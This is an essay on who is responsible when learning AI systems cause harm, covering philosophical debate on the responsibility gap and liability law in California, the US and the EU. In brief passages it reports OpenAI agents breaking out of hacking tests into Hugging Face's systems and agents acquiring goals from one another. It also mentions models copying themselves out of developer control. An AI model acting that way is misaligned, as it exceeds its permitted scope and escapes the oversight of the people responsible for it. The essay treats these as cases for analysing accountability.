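Matthias's argument depends heavily on how much a person must be able to predict. In a footnote on statistical prediction, he writes that even if a manufacturer knows that 97 per cent of lifts operate within 1 per cent of their best performance, this is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible.

It is too demanding to require that someone foresee the exact outcome before they can be blamed for it. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian deserves blame because the danger was obvious, even though the driver could not have predicted whom they would hit, or whether they would hit anyone. In negligence law, likewise, only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable. Matthias imagines a version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child. Sony may not have foreseen the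 galloping, but a company that sells a robot able to change how it moves can expect it to bump into people sometimes, and can cap its speed.

A defender of the gap can reply that predicting a kind of harm shows only that the maker took a risk, and taking a risk is not always wrong. The drunk driver had no good reason to take one, whereas the lung-cancer program in Matthias's own example is meant for places without an experienced pathologist. Its programmers made it lean towards false alarms because a missed cancer is worse, so they know what kind of mistake it will make. Matthias still excuses them, because they did the best they could and the program's limits were clear beforehand.

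This excuse is a good one, but it has little to do with unpredictability, since it would work equally well for a medical test that involved no learning. We need evidence to determine how often developers can foresee the kinds of harm their systems cause, but even if they always could, there would still be some harms for which nobody deserves blame.

### Blame for releasing the system

Perhaps the maker is at fault for releasing an unpredictable machine. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers against him. The leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted and armed children in central Africa, is responsible for the killings those children carried out, even though they were almost competent to make their own decisions. Likewise, it is negligent to let a learner driver take a car out alone. An officer who deploys a nearly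 autonomous weapon should not escape blame either.

Danaher considers the related suggestion that it is always reckless to build a highly autonomous machine that could do harm. He replies that people do not treat the makers of other useful devices this way, and that it would be unfair to blame designers for behaviour they could not reasonably expect. Large teams also build these systems, so any remaining blame may be divided among so many people that each person's share does not match the gravity of a death. Matthias allows that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning, but adds that there may have been no safer system to choose.

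These replies shield only careful makers from blame. OpenAI could not excuse the Hugging Face intrusion just by calling it unpredictable, because the company had earlier warning signs and was not monitoring the models' reasoning during the tests.

Simpson and Müller describe two cases in which people are harmed even though everyone took reasonable care. In the first, engineers built a bridge to the required standard, an official inspected it, and drivers kept to the weight limit, but rain of a severity expected once in 300 years brought it down, killing people. The deaths are nobody's fault, because the money needed to make the bridge strong enough to survive could do more good elsewhere. In the second, a malaria drug causes hallucinations in some patients, within an acceptable rate of, say, 1 in 1,000. The company may owe those patients compensation, but it did nothing wrong by selling the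 drug.

Simpson and Müller call the reliability that morality or law demands of a system its *tolerance level*. For autonomous weapons, they require that the risk to civilians be lower than it would be with human soldiers, and as low as is technically feasible. A good average is not enough. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death and a government can choose between two policies:

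| | Risk to each of 19 million people | Risk to each of the other 1 million | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| Policy E | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Policy F | 1 in 19 million | 1 in 100,000 | 11 |

Policy F saves the most lives, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as they would be with no policy. Simpson and Müller think this is wrong without further justification. A loan model that reduces mistaken refusals overall but increases them for people on daily pay has the same structure, with much lower stakes. The bank could not prove that it took reasonable care just by quoting the model's average accuracy.

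Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that the comparison with bridges settles much, because they say it is still disputed whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI as engineers do for bridges. That dispute makes it harder to tell which harms are nobody's fault, but some still are, because some developers will have done everything that anyone could fairly ask of them. The remaining gap in responsibility is much narrower than the one Matthias described. It arises when harm occurs despite reasonable care, whether or not machine learning is involved.

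### Forbid, volunteer or accept

People who believe in the responsibility gap disagree about what to do. Sparrow would keep autonomous weapons out of war. He argues that an army owes its enemies, at a minimum, somebody who can answer for the decision to kill them. His conclusion rests on a principle about just war, so it does not easily apply to systems that run lifts or assess loans. Matthias thinks giving up learning machines is unrealistic, because simpler programs cannot do jobs such as running 16 lifts in a 90-floor tower. He calls for changes in morality and law but does not say what they should be.

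Another option is "blank check" responsibility, which Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. A person of sufficiently high standing volunteers to accept responsibility for whatever the machines do. This consent partly answers Sparrow's worry that it would be unfair to punish an officer for decisions the officer did not control. Still, agreeing to take the blame is different from deserving it. If a general resigns over a bombing she could not have foreseen, people may admire her more than they resent her.

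Danaher examines a similar proposal, that senior managers should answer for their company's robots as commanders answer for their troops. If the rule were clear in advance, managers would know what they were accepting and might be more careful. But he recalls Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed for crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. Many people think that verdict was unjust. A strict rule could also slow the development of useful robots, and it would be hard to apply to loose networks of developers with nobody in charge.

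Danaher's later paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), defends accepting some responsibility gaps. It starts from choices in which every option wrongs somebody, such as when a doctor can save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50. People may persuade themselves that there is no real conflict, make the choice and live with it, or hand it to someone else, who then bears the distress. A machine can make the choice without suffering, but this relieves people only if they also stop looking for a human to blame afterwards. Danaher limits the proposal to tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions.

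The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegation removes no responsibility. If hospital managers let a machine divide the budget, they must answer for the result because they chose to delegate. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even if the resulting allocation is not, as when two parties take a dispute to an arbitrator. He also argues that nobody should be blamed for a truly tragic choice. But then managers who divided the budget themselves would be blameless too, and the machine would not have created the gap. Its benefit would be psychological, because it would help people give up a habit of blame that was always unfair.

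Companies could abuse this argument by describing ordinary decisions as tragic ones. Danaher discusses Facebook, which denied responsibility for past antisemitic advertising by citing the complexity of its recommendation system, even though it controlled the system and earned money from the ads. He agrees that such evasion needs to be prevented. The supermarket worker's loan was not a tragic choice either, since the bank could have asked her for a payslip.

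## The view that those who set the objective and release the system answer

Matthias concentrates on what people can predict after a machine has learned. Many of his critics look instead at the decisions people made earlier, when they chose the objective, judged the system ready, and released it. These critics say that anyone who was careless in those decisions is to blame for the harm that follows, but that if everyone was careful, the harm was an accident and nobody needs to be blamed.

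### Philosophers who deny the gap

In 2018, Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer set a strict test for a responsibility gap. As Königs (2022) reports in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, they require a case in which it is surely appropriate to hold somebody responsible, but there is nobody we could justly hold responsible under our everyday practice. Few cases would pass, because if someone was careless, we can hold that person responsible, and if nobody was, it is hard to see why holding somebody responsible would be appropriate.

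Köhler later developed a positive account alone in *Instrumental Robots* (2020), which compares AI systems with working animals. People who breed and train police dogs must train them well enough for the job, give handlers reasonable control and warn buyers of the risks. Handlers must keep the dogs from hurting bystanders. Nobody can predict everything a dog will do, but this does not excuse a careless trainer. Köhler argues that AI developers have even stricter duties because they have much more control over what they make.

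Unpredictability matters only where it brings danger. Nobody can predict the moves of the best chess programs, but those moves hurt no one. Köhler considers it reckless to send out an armed robot when nobody can predict how it will carry out its task. The developers of a self-driving car can test it until it is reliable, but as with any risky instrument, they can never rule out a crash. If the risk was low enough and everyone took due care, Köhler would call the crash an accident.

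Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, disputes Matthias's claim about control. Suppose an officer orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it mistakenly bombs soldiers who are surrendering. On Himmelreich's definition, the officer controls an outcome if it would happen in all relevantly similar situations in which the officer gives the order, and would not happen without the order. There are two ways to describe the outcome:

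- **Outcome A:** the drone bombs these soldiers.
- **Outcome B:** the drone goes on patrol and bombs some target or none.

The officer controls B, and with it the risk of a wrongful bombing, but not A, because in a similar situation the drone might have chosen another target. Himmelreich thinks this is enough control for responsibility. A killer who operates a machine that randomly kills one of two victims does not control which of them dies, yet we hold the killer responsible.

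Someone can be responsible in this sense without being blameworthy. Himmelreich describes a mountain-rescue commander who sends rangers on a risky mission to save an injured climber. The climber and one ranger die. The commander must justify the decision, and perhaps apologise, but deserves blame only if it was negligent or reckless. Similarly, the bank controls whether its model decides on loans at all, so it owes the supermarket worker an explanation. That control does not show whether the bank was careless, since a careful bank would have it too.

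In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, so he disagrees both with pessimists who would scale back AI and with optimists who want to bridge the gap. According to Sætra (2021), in *Confounding Complexity of Machine Action*, Tigard treats responsibility as plural, meaning attributability, accountability or answerability. Roughly, we can judge what an act reveals about a person's character, resent how the person treated others, or ask for the person's reasons. A head of lending who tested the model thoroughly may deserve no resentment but still owe reasons. Because responsibility takes several forms, they are unlikely to all be absent at once. But this does not close what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the culpability gap, because giving reasons does not replace blame when blame is called for.

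Königs leaves open whether responsibility gaps exist and asks when they are supposed to occur. He imagines an engineer who releases an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks. It injures bystanders, and she is to blame even though she could not have predicted its behaviour. Those who believe in gaps could insist that the vehicle's autonomy excuses her, but that is implausible. They could instead say that autonomy excuses only careful people, but then they need an example of conduct that would deserve blame if it led an ordinary machine to cause harm, but not if it led an autonomous one to do so. Königs thinks nobody has given such an example.

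He also argues that a gap limited to careful people would do little harm, since careless developers would still face blame, claims for compensation and punishment. Champagne, who earlier co-wrote the "blank check" proposal, objects in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is partly about definitions, since Königs accepts that under the strict definition used by Köhler, Roughley and Sauer, he would have to conclude that there are no gaps.

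Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, complain that such arguments play the problem down. They point out that an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than her colleagues is still responsible if she does something wrong, and that her good record does not make the wrong an accident. That is true of employees, who can be at fault themselves. A loan model cannot be at fault, so any wrongdoing must lie in the decisions of the people around it, and they may have done nothing wrong. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke also object that knowing something might go wrong does not make a person responsible when it does. A traveller who takes sensible precautions is not responsible for being robbed on holiday. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that releasing a risky system is enough for blame, but not to Köhler and Königs, who also require carelessness.

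### Five layers of decisions

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI brings an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. Hilbert, in an October 2026 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, sets out where that abundance might be found. He divides the making and use of an AI system into five layers, each with people who make deliberate choices.

| Layer | Who acts | What they decide | In the loan example |
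|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Investors, developer | What the system should optimise | The penalty for bad forecasts of default |
| 1. Training | Developer | Data, design and feedback | Relying on records with almost nobody on daily pay |
| 2. Deployment | Provider, deployer | Purpose, audience, safeguards and warnings | Letting the model refuse applicants without review |
| 3. Use | User | Particular instructions | Submitting the worker's application |
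| 4. Duty of care | User, operator | Whether to accept or correct the results | Looking into complaints and suspending the model |

A choice at Layer 0 can do harm even when the people making it mean no harm. Hilbert cites an algorithm for deciding which patients should receive extra care. Its designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs but had it predict health costs, which were easier to measure. At the same risk score, Black patients were sicker than White patients. Nobody programmed that difference, but it can be traced to the decision to predict costs.

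In another of Hilbert's examples, the problem is at Layer 2. A company builds a chatbot that searches the web but does not connect a user's messages with one another. Someone mentions a school shooting, then asks for a map of a school and the addresses of gun shops, and the chatbot does not flag the danger. Hilbert shifts responsibility from the developer of the underlying model towards the company that removed the memory and released the chatbot without safeguards.

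Hilbert grades each person's responsibility by how specific their intention was. A user who deliberately coaxes a harmful answer out of a chatbot intended something close to that answer, while the developer chose only the process that made it possible. Where the intention was less specific, responsibility depends on what the person knew or should have known. He borrows the scale of purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence from the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law. He would then divide liability among the layers.

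Hilbert discloses that he has given expert testimony in ongoing litigation over social media algorithms and AI, which his theory would affect. He also thanks Matt Bergman, a lawyer whose firm represents thousands of people suing social media companies. Neither fact refutes his argument, but the article is advocacy as well as analysis, and it presents existing law as closer to his conclusion than some of his examples support.

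### The odds on a die

Hilbert explains the grading with dice. Someone who makes a die that can land only one way knows the result of every throw, while the maker of a fair six-sided die chooses only the probabilities. Hilbert then supposes that throwing the same number five times in a row causes damage. He puts the chance of this at 0.01 per cent and suggests that a clear warning might shift responsibility from the designer to the user.

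The figure is right for one named number, such as five sixes:

(1/6)^5 = 1/7,776, or about 0.013 per cent

But in Hilbert's example any number will do. There are six ways for that to happen:

6 × (1/6)^5 = 1/1,296, or about 0.077 per cent

The harm is therefore six times as likely as first calculated. If a million buyers each throw the die five times, the maker should expect about 770 harmful runs, compared with 130 for five sixes. The maker can still foresee roughly how many people will suffer without knowing who they will be, as Hilbert argues. But the mistake shows that a warning can be badly wrong if it describes the dangerous outcome too narrowly.

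A warning also does not help people who never chose to use the system. If the software company warned the bank that its model was unreliable for unusual patterns of pay, the bank would bear more responsibility, but the supermarket worker would still not have agreed to the risk.

Hilbert also compares a language model to a die with astronomically many sides. The comparison fits the maker's role, since developers choose how to train the model and training shapes the probabilities. But anyone can calculate the odds for a fair die, while a model's odds may be unknown even to its developer. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image classifiers performed similarly on the standard test but differently on unusual pictures, so a developer who released one without further tests would not have known how it would handle such pictures. Whether that is careless depends on how dangerous the unknown outputs could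 be and on what affordable testing would have found.

### From causes to fault

Hilbert insists that the chain of human intention behind an AI output is never broken, only "more or less attenuated". Even if he is right, this explains only where the output came from. Simpson and Müller's bridge also resulted from an unbroken chain of human decisions, yet nobody was at fault when it collapsed.

Hilbert's own test for unexpected behaviour fills this gap. He asks whether this category of harm was a foreseeable risk of the enterprise, and whether a reasonable alternative design could have reduced it. Both questions are sensible, but the answer to either may be no, so the five layers are best understood as a list of people whose conduct we should examine. Hilbert also puts strict liability at the bottom of his scale for civil cases, below negligence. A strictly liable developer may owe money without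 having done anything wrong.

He tries to get closer to showing fault by citing the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who argued that people intend the means they take to their ends. This works when a person picks the means, but with a learning system, people choose the end and the system finds the means, sometimes one they would have forbidden. OpenAI wanted its agents to score well on a hacking test, but that does not show that anyone there intended them to break into Hugging Face. The company may have been careless in leaving that route open, which is a different accusation and needs different evidence.

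Grading people's responsibility by how specific their intentions were also has an odd consequence. A bank that tells its model to maximise profit has a vaguer intention about whom to refuse than a bank that carefully lists its criteria, so it would be held less responsible, which it should not be. Hilbert can avoid this result because he also counts what the bank should have known, but then responsibility depends mostly on foresight and little on the specificity of the intention.

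Sætra worries that accepting unpredictability as an excuse would give designers an incentive to make their systems less predictable, or to take bigger risks because other people would bear the harm. He adds that AlphaGo's moves were unpredictable only in practice, since a far better mind could in principle have worked them out. The point about incentives is stronger, because whether an ordinary engineer took reasonable care doesn't depend on what a superhuman observer could have predicted.

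People who were not at fault may still have responsibilities. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argues that computing professionals are ethically required to take responsibility for the systems they design, even when they are not to blame for the harm. Like Himmelreich's rescue commander, they have a connection with the outcome that a bystander lacks. In the loan case, they could take responsibility by explaining the refusal to the supermarket worker and repairing the model, without admitting negligence. Hilbert's layers would help identify the people who owe her this.

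### Parents and children

Hilbert models all five layers on the relationship between parents and children. He writes that a parent who gives a 15-year-old driving lessons cannot fully control the car but is still liable.

The law is more lenient to parents than this suggests. In England and most of the United States, parents are liable for their own carelessness, such as lending a car to a child they know to be reckless, but not for what a child does merely because they are the parents. Many American states also make parents pay for damage that a child causes deliberately, usually up to a fixed limit. Most of Hilbert's examples involve the parents' own carelessness: negligent entrustment, negligent supervision, and a case in which parents had a duty to act once they knew about their child's cyberbullying. In his remaining example, the parent is liable as the owner of the car, not for having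 raised the driver.

The comparison therefore supports holding developers liable for their own carelessness, but not for everything their systems do. Sparrow even uses the comparison to excuse programmers.

In another respect, though, the comparison with parents understates developers' responsibility. Köhler notes that an adult has less control over a child, who has goals of its own, than a driver has over an automated car. Developers can select what a system learns from, test many versions, release only the best one and later withdraw it from use. Parents cannot do this with a child. Köhler's dog trainers are closer to AI developers, because they prepare an animal for a particular job and can decide not to sell it.

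### Systems that change their own objectives

Hilbert thinks the chain would break only if a system could replace its objective with one that did not derive from any human intention. He says no existing system can do this. In some current designs, one model produces the reward signal for training another, but he thinks this only adds a link, since people gave the supervising model its task.

The exception is so narrow that almost nothing could qualify for it. A more realistic difficulty is that the chain could remain unbroken while the human intention at its start became too vague to matter. People might ask one model to write the objective for a second, whose copies then pick up new goals from each other, as some of OpenAI's agents did. Somebody's intention would still have led to the result, but under Hilbert's grading that person might bear very little responsibility for it.

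Köhler's argument works better here because it does not depend on tracing the objective. People decide to deploy a system that may change its goals and that nobody can reliably stop, and that decision could be reckless even if every later goal came from the machine. In their defence, the developers would have to argue that they had good evidence the system would not change dangerously, or that they had limited what it could do if it did.

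### Two American policies

California has made part of this view law. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from defending themselves in a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell introduced the bill, AB 316. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), her office cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

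The first version, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), had no clause to protect other defences. According to a later analysis by the California Legislature (2025), amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence a defendant could still present. If the supermarket worker sued the bank in California, the final law would affect the bank's arguments as follows:

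| What the bank might argue | Does section 1714.46 bar it? |
|---|---|
| The model refused her autonomously, so the bank is not liable | Yes |
| The refusal did not cause her loss | No |
| Nobody could reasonably have expected this kind of harm | No |
| The software company was partly or wholly at fault | No |

The law does not make the bank liable just because it used AI. The worker would still have to prove her case under the ordinary rules, including California's long-standing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

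The statute may prove narrower than it looks. A bank that cannot defend itself by blaming the model's autonomy can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model would learn to do. This is very close to Matthias's argument, and the statute expressly lets defendants present evidence about foreseeability. Judges will have to decide when such evidence amounts to the forbidden defence. The statute does at least prevent a defendant from winning merely by pointing to the system's autonomy, which matches the philosophers' claim that autonomy does not excuse carelessness.

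At the federal level, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has taken a similar position without asking for new laws. *A view from DC*, an October 2026 column by Zweifel-Keegan, reports his remarks at a Reuters event on 25 September. Ferguson criticised companies for describing AI agents as if they were people, which he saw as an attempt to avoid liability. He said nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" when a tool does what someone told it to do.

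Two years earlier, Ferguson had opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose writing software could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that the agency was stretching its powers by penalising a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool. The FTC cancelled the settlement in 2025 under his leadership. The two positions are compatible, because in the Rytr case he objected to punishing a company before anyone had shown that its product did substantial harm, whereas the agents had already broken into Hugging Face's systems.

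However, Ferguson's comparison works best when a tool does what someone told it to do, and nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. The owner of a power saw is responsible for the cuts they meant to make, but if the saw starts by itself at night, we need to know who built it, who maintained it and who left it plugged in. Calling an agent a tool rules out blaming the agent, but it doesn't settle whether the developer, the deployer or the user is responsible.

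By 30 September, news reports had revealed that the FTC was formally investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the investigation reportedly covers the companies' safety controls for agents, their handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments. An investigation does not establish that any of the three broke the law.

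## The view that payment should not depend on fault

If a learning system injures someone even though everyone took reasonable care, most of the arguments so far imply that nobody deserves blame, but the injured person still has medical bills. Supporters of strict liability would make the maker pay those bills. Like Danaher, they separate compensation from blame.

A pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot never agreed to the risk. The robot's maker created that risk, earns money from it, and knows more about the robot than anyone else does. The maker can also spread the cost of an accident over thousands of sales, whereas the pedestrian may lose a year's income at once.

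The best of these reasons is that the maker chose to impose the risk for its own profit. If it does not pay for the accidents, the people its robots injure are in effect subsidising its business. The maker's knowledge counts for less when behaviour is learned, because learned behaviour can surprise even the developer. The ability to spread losses is not a reason to choose the maker in particular, since a government can spread them more widely through taxes.

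The law already requires payment without fault for some dangerous activities. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, explains that in many places the owner of a tiger must pay for any injury it causes, whatever precautions the owner took. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, gives the example of blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected even when everyone is careful. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, thinks advanced AI belongs in the same legal category because no safeguard removes all of the risk. His main example is the OpenAI agents' break-ins, but an ordinary negligence claim might succeed there, and strict liability matters most when the maker did nothing careless.

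### A $5 million accident

Many American courts and scholars describe reasonable care with the *Hand formula*. Judge Learned Hand proposed it in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Write B for the cost of a precaution, P for the probability of the harm it would prevent and L for the size of that harm. Skipping the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Suppose each delivery robot that a company puts into service has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $5 million injury, for an expected cost of $500 per robot. Extra sensors would prevent the injury but cost $800 per robot. Because the sensors cost more than the expected injury, the company is not negligent in leaving them out, and a pedestrian injured by one of its robots receives no compensation if payment depends on fault.

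| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company buy the $800 sensors? | No | No |
| Who bears the $5 million loss? | The pedestrian | The company |
| Average accident cost to the company, per robot | $0 | $500 |

Strict liability does not make the company fit the sensors, because paying for accidents is still cheaper. It makes the company pay the average accident cost of $500, which it can add to the price. If the sensors cost $300, a sensible company would buy them under either negligence or strict liability. The rules also differ on whether a robot is worth deploying at all. If a robot would earn the company $400 but cost pedestrians $500 on average, the company would gain by deploying it under negligence but lose money under strict liability.

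The calculation requires a value for P, which the parties may dispute when the system is a learned one. If the true chance was 1 in 5,000, the expected harm was $1,000 and the company should have bought the sensors. Under a negligence rule, a court would therefore have to decide what the company should have believed about P. Under strict liability, it would not. Porcaro sees this as an advantage, because judges and juries would not have to interpret current AI research to decide what reasonable care was.

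Arnold (2023), of the Institute for Law & AI, argues in *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate, that when a model shows an unexpected ability, courts may call the resulting harm unforeseeable and leave the victim without compensation. Arnold proposed strict liability for a narrower class of behaviour, including models that copy themselves out of their developer's control or pursue their own goals. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, also questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from AI agents.

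### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, contains the most detailed rules on liability without fault for learned behaviour. It will apply to products that companies first market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. The full adopted text, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), opens with numbered recitals, which help courts interpret the articles but do not create rules.

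Matthias's robot dog, which gallops into a child, is a good test case for the rules. Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs inside the dog or on a remote server, so the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. So does a company that sells someone else's system under its own brand. Information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product. The recitals do not settle whether a chatbot's bad advice is information or the behaviour of software.

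A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect, so the maker cannot avoid liability simply by listing every danger in the manual. They must also consider how any ability to keep learning affects the product. A recital adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This comes close to rejecting Matthias's excuse outright, since Sony would have designed the dog to change how it moves.

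Under the directive, liability depends more on the product's safety than on the maker's conduct, which helps many victims, but the maker still does not have to pay for every accident. The child's parents must prove that the dog was defective, that the child was hurt, and that the defect caused the injury. With the delivery robots, a court might decide that the public cannot expect zero risk, particularly if the robots are safer than vans. The pedestrian would then lose under EU law as well. A tiger's owner could not make this argument, because the victim does not have to show that the tiger was defective.

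### Evidence and presumptions

The parents will not have the dog's training records. If they present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form. According to the recitals, the company may have to compile new documents to do this. That matters for a learned system because there may be no existing document that explains why the dog galloped.

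The directive then lets courts presume some facts unless the manufacturer disproves them:

| What has happened in the case | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence it owes | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
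| The claimant has proved a defect, and the damage is typical of it | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last row is the most useful for victims of learning systems. The European Union gives machine learning as an example of the complexity that can make proof excessively difficult, and the parents could show that difficulty without explaining how the system works. They would still need evidence beyond the injury itself that a defect was likely.

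### What the manufacturer can still argue

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. The dog's maker could try this, since the dog learned to gallop in the child's home. But the defence fails if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, and a recital extends this to machine-learning algorithms. If a system learns so much that it counts as substantially modified, the law treats it as a product newly placed on the market at the time of the change.

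The *state-of-the-art defence* is more likely to help a manufacturer. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. The relevant time also includes any period after the sale in which the manufacturer still controls the product, for example because it can send updates, so later research can defeat the defence. Member states may keep existing laws that deny the defence, or deny it for specific categories of product on public-interest grounds.

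As with foreseeability, the outcome depends largely on how broadly a court describes the defect. Perhaps nobody could have discovered that the dog would gallop, but an engineer could have found that it might learn to move dangerously fast. The recital on unexpected behaviour supports the broader description, and under the narrower one the defence would excuse makers of learning products in exactly the cases the recital covers. Courts have not yet chosen between the two, so for now a careful maker has a reasonable chance of avoiding payment for a genuinely novel failure.

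### The losses left out

The parents could claim for the child's medical costs, and for pain and suffering if national law allows it. The directive also covers death, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. A contract cannot remove this liability towards the injured person, and national law cannot cap it.

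The directive would not cover the supermarket worker's $900, because it excludes *pure economic loss*, meaning lost money without any injury, damaged property or lost data. Discrimination and breaches of privacy do not create liability by themselves either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money. Companies, including Hugging Face, cannot claim at all.

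A second law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims for losses outside the product rules, but withdrew it in 2025 during a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules on 22 October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, nobody calls it innovative and the manufacturer has to pay.

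The new directive already treats someone injured by defective AI much like someone injured by a charger. Van Sparrentak's other demand, that liability should cover testing and development, would change the law more. Jahangir (2026) also notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm caused before commercial release. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The Act regulates how companies build and sell AI but gives victims no right to compensation.

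### Design defects in the United States

American product liability law is mostly state law, and it distinguishes defects in manufacturing, warnings and design. A bottle with a hidden crack has a manufacturing defect because it departs from its design. A learned model rarely has this kind of defect, because its copies are normally identical and no blueprint specifies the right answer to every input. Most disputes about learned behaviour will therefore concern design or warnings.

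Some courts ask whether a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Many instead compare its risks and benefits, and require the victim to identify a reasonable alternative design. For a learned system, the "design" can sensibly mean the objective, the training data, the limits on outputs or the lack of an age check, but not the individual weights, since nobody chose them. Hilbert finds that most courts have examined digital products feature by feature in this way.

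Strict liability is much like negligence when it depends on comparing risks with benefits. The pedestrian would probably lose again, because her alternative design is a robot with $800 sensors that prevent $500 of expected harm. The child hurt by the robot dog has a better claim, since a speed limit would cost almost nothing. A model trained from another random seed might also have been safer, but it is a reasonable alternative only if the developer could have used affordable tests to find out which copy to release.

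The best-known case on these questions ended without a verdict. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. The defendants argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage. She allowed the product claims to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it.

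Conway's distinction works for a missing age check but is harder to apply to what the model learned. A tendency to respond badly to a distressed teenager comes from training but appears only in the model's words. Hilbert concedes that courts lack a clear basis for separating product from speech when the speech itself causes the harm.

In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and several others. The court filings contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026), and the companies did not disclose the terms. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. No jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but a preliminary ruling by one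 trial court does not bind them.

Porcaro's proposal would avoid arguments about defects, because victims of an ultrahazardous activity do not have to prove one. He admits that the doctrine traditionally covers physical harm, not financial loss or stolen data. Courts also usually ask whether an activity is in common use, which might exempt ordinary chatbots but should not exempt hacking tests with the safeguards switched off. In *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, Kovacs (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question in the United States.

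### Useful systems, lost money and empty accounts

Strict liability could discourage systems that do more good than harm. Suppose a robot earns its maker $400, causes $500 of expected harm and gives the public $2,000 of benefits that the maker cannot charge for. Its benefits far exceed its harm, but a maker that had to pay for the accidents would lose $100 on it. Defenders of strict liability usually reply that a government that wants such robots can subsidise them, and that this is fairer than leaving a few injured pedestrians to bear the losses.

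Open-source developers who give a model away cannot raise its price to cover liability. The EU exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects. Kahn also worries that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for any harm its customers cause with a model has some reason to run the service itself.

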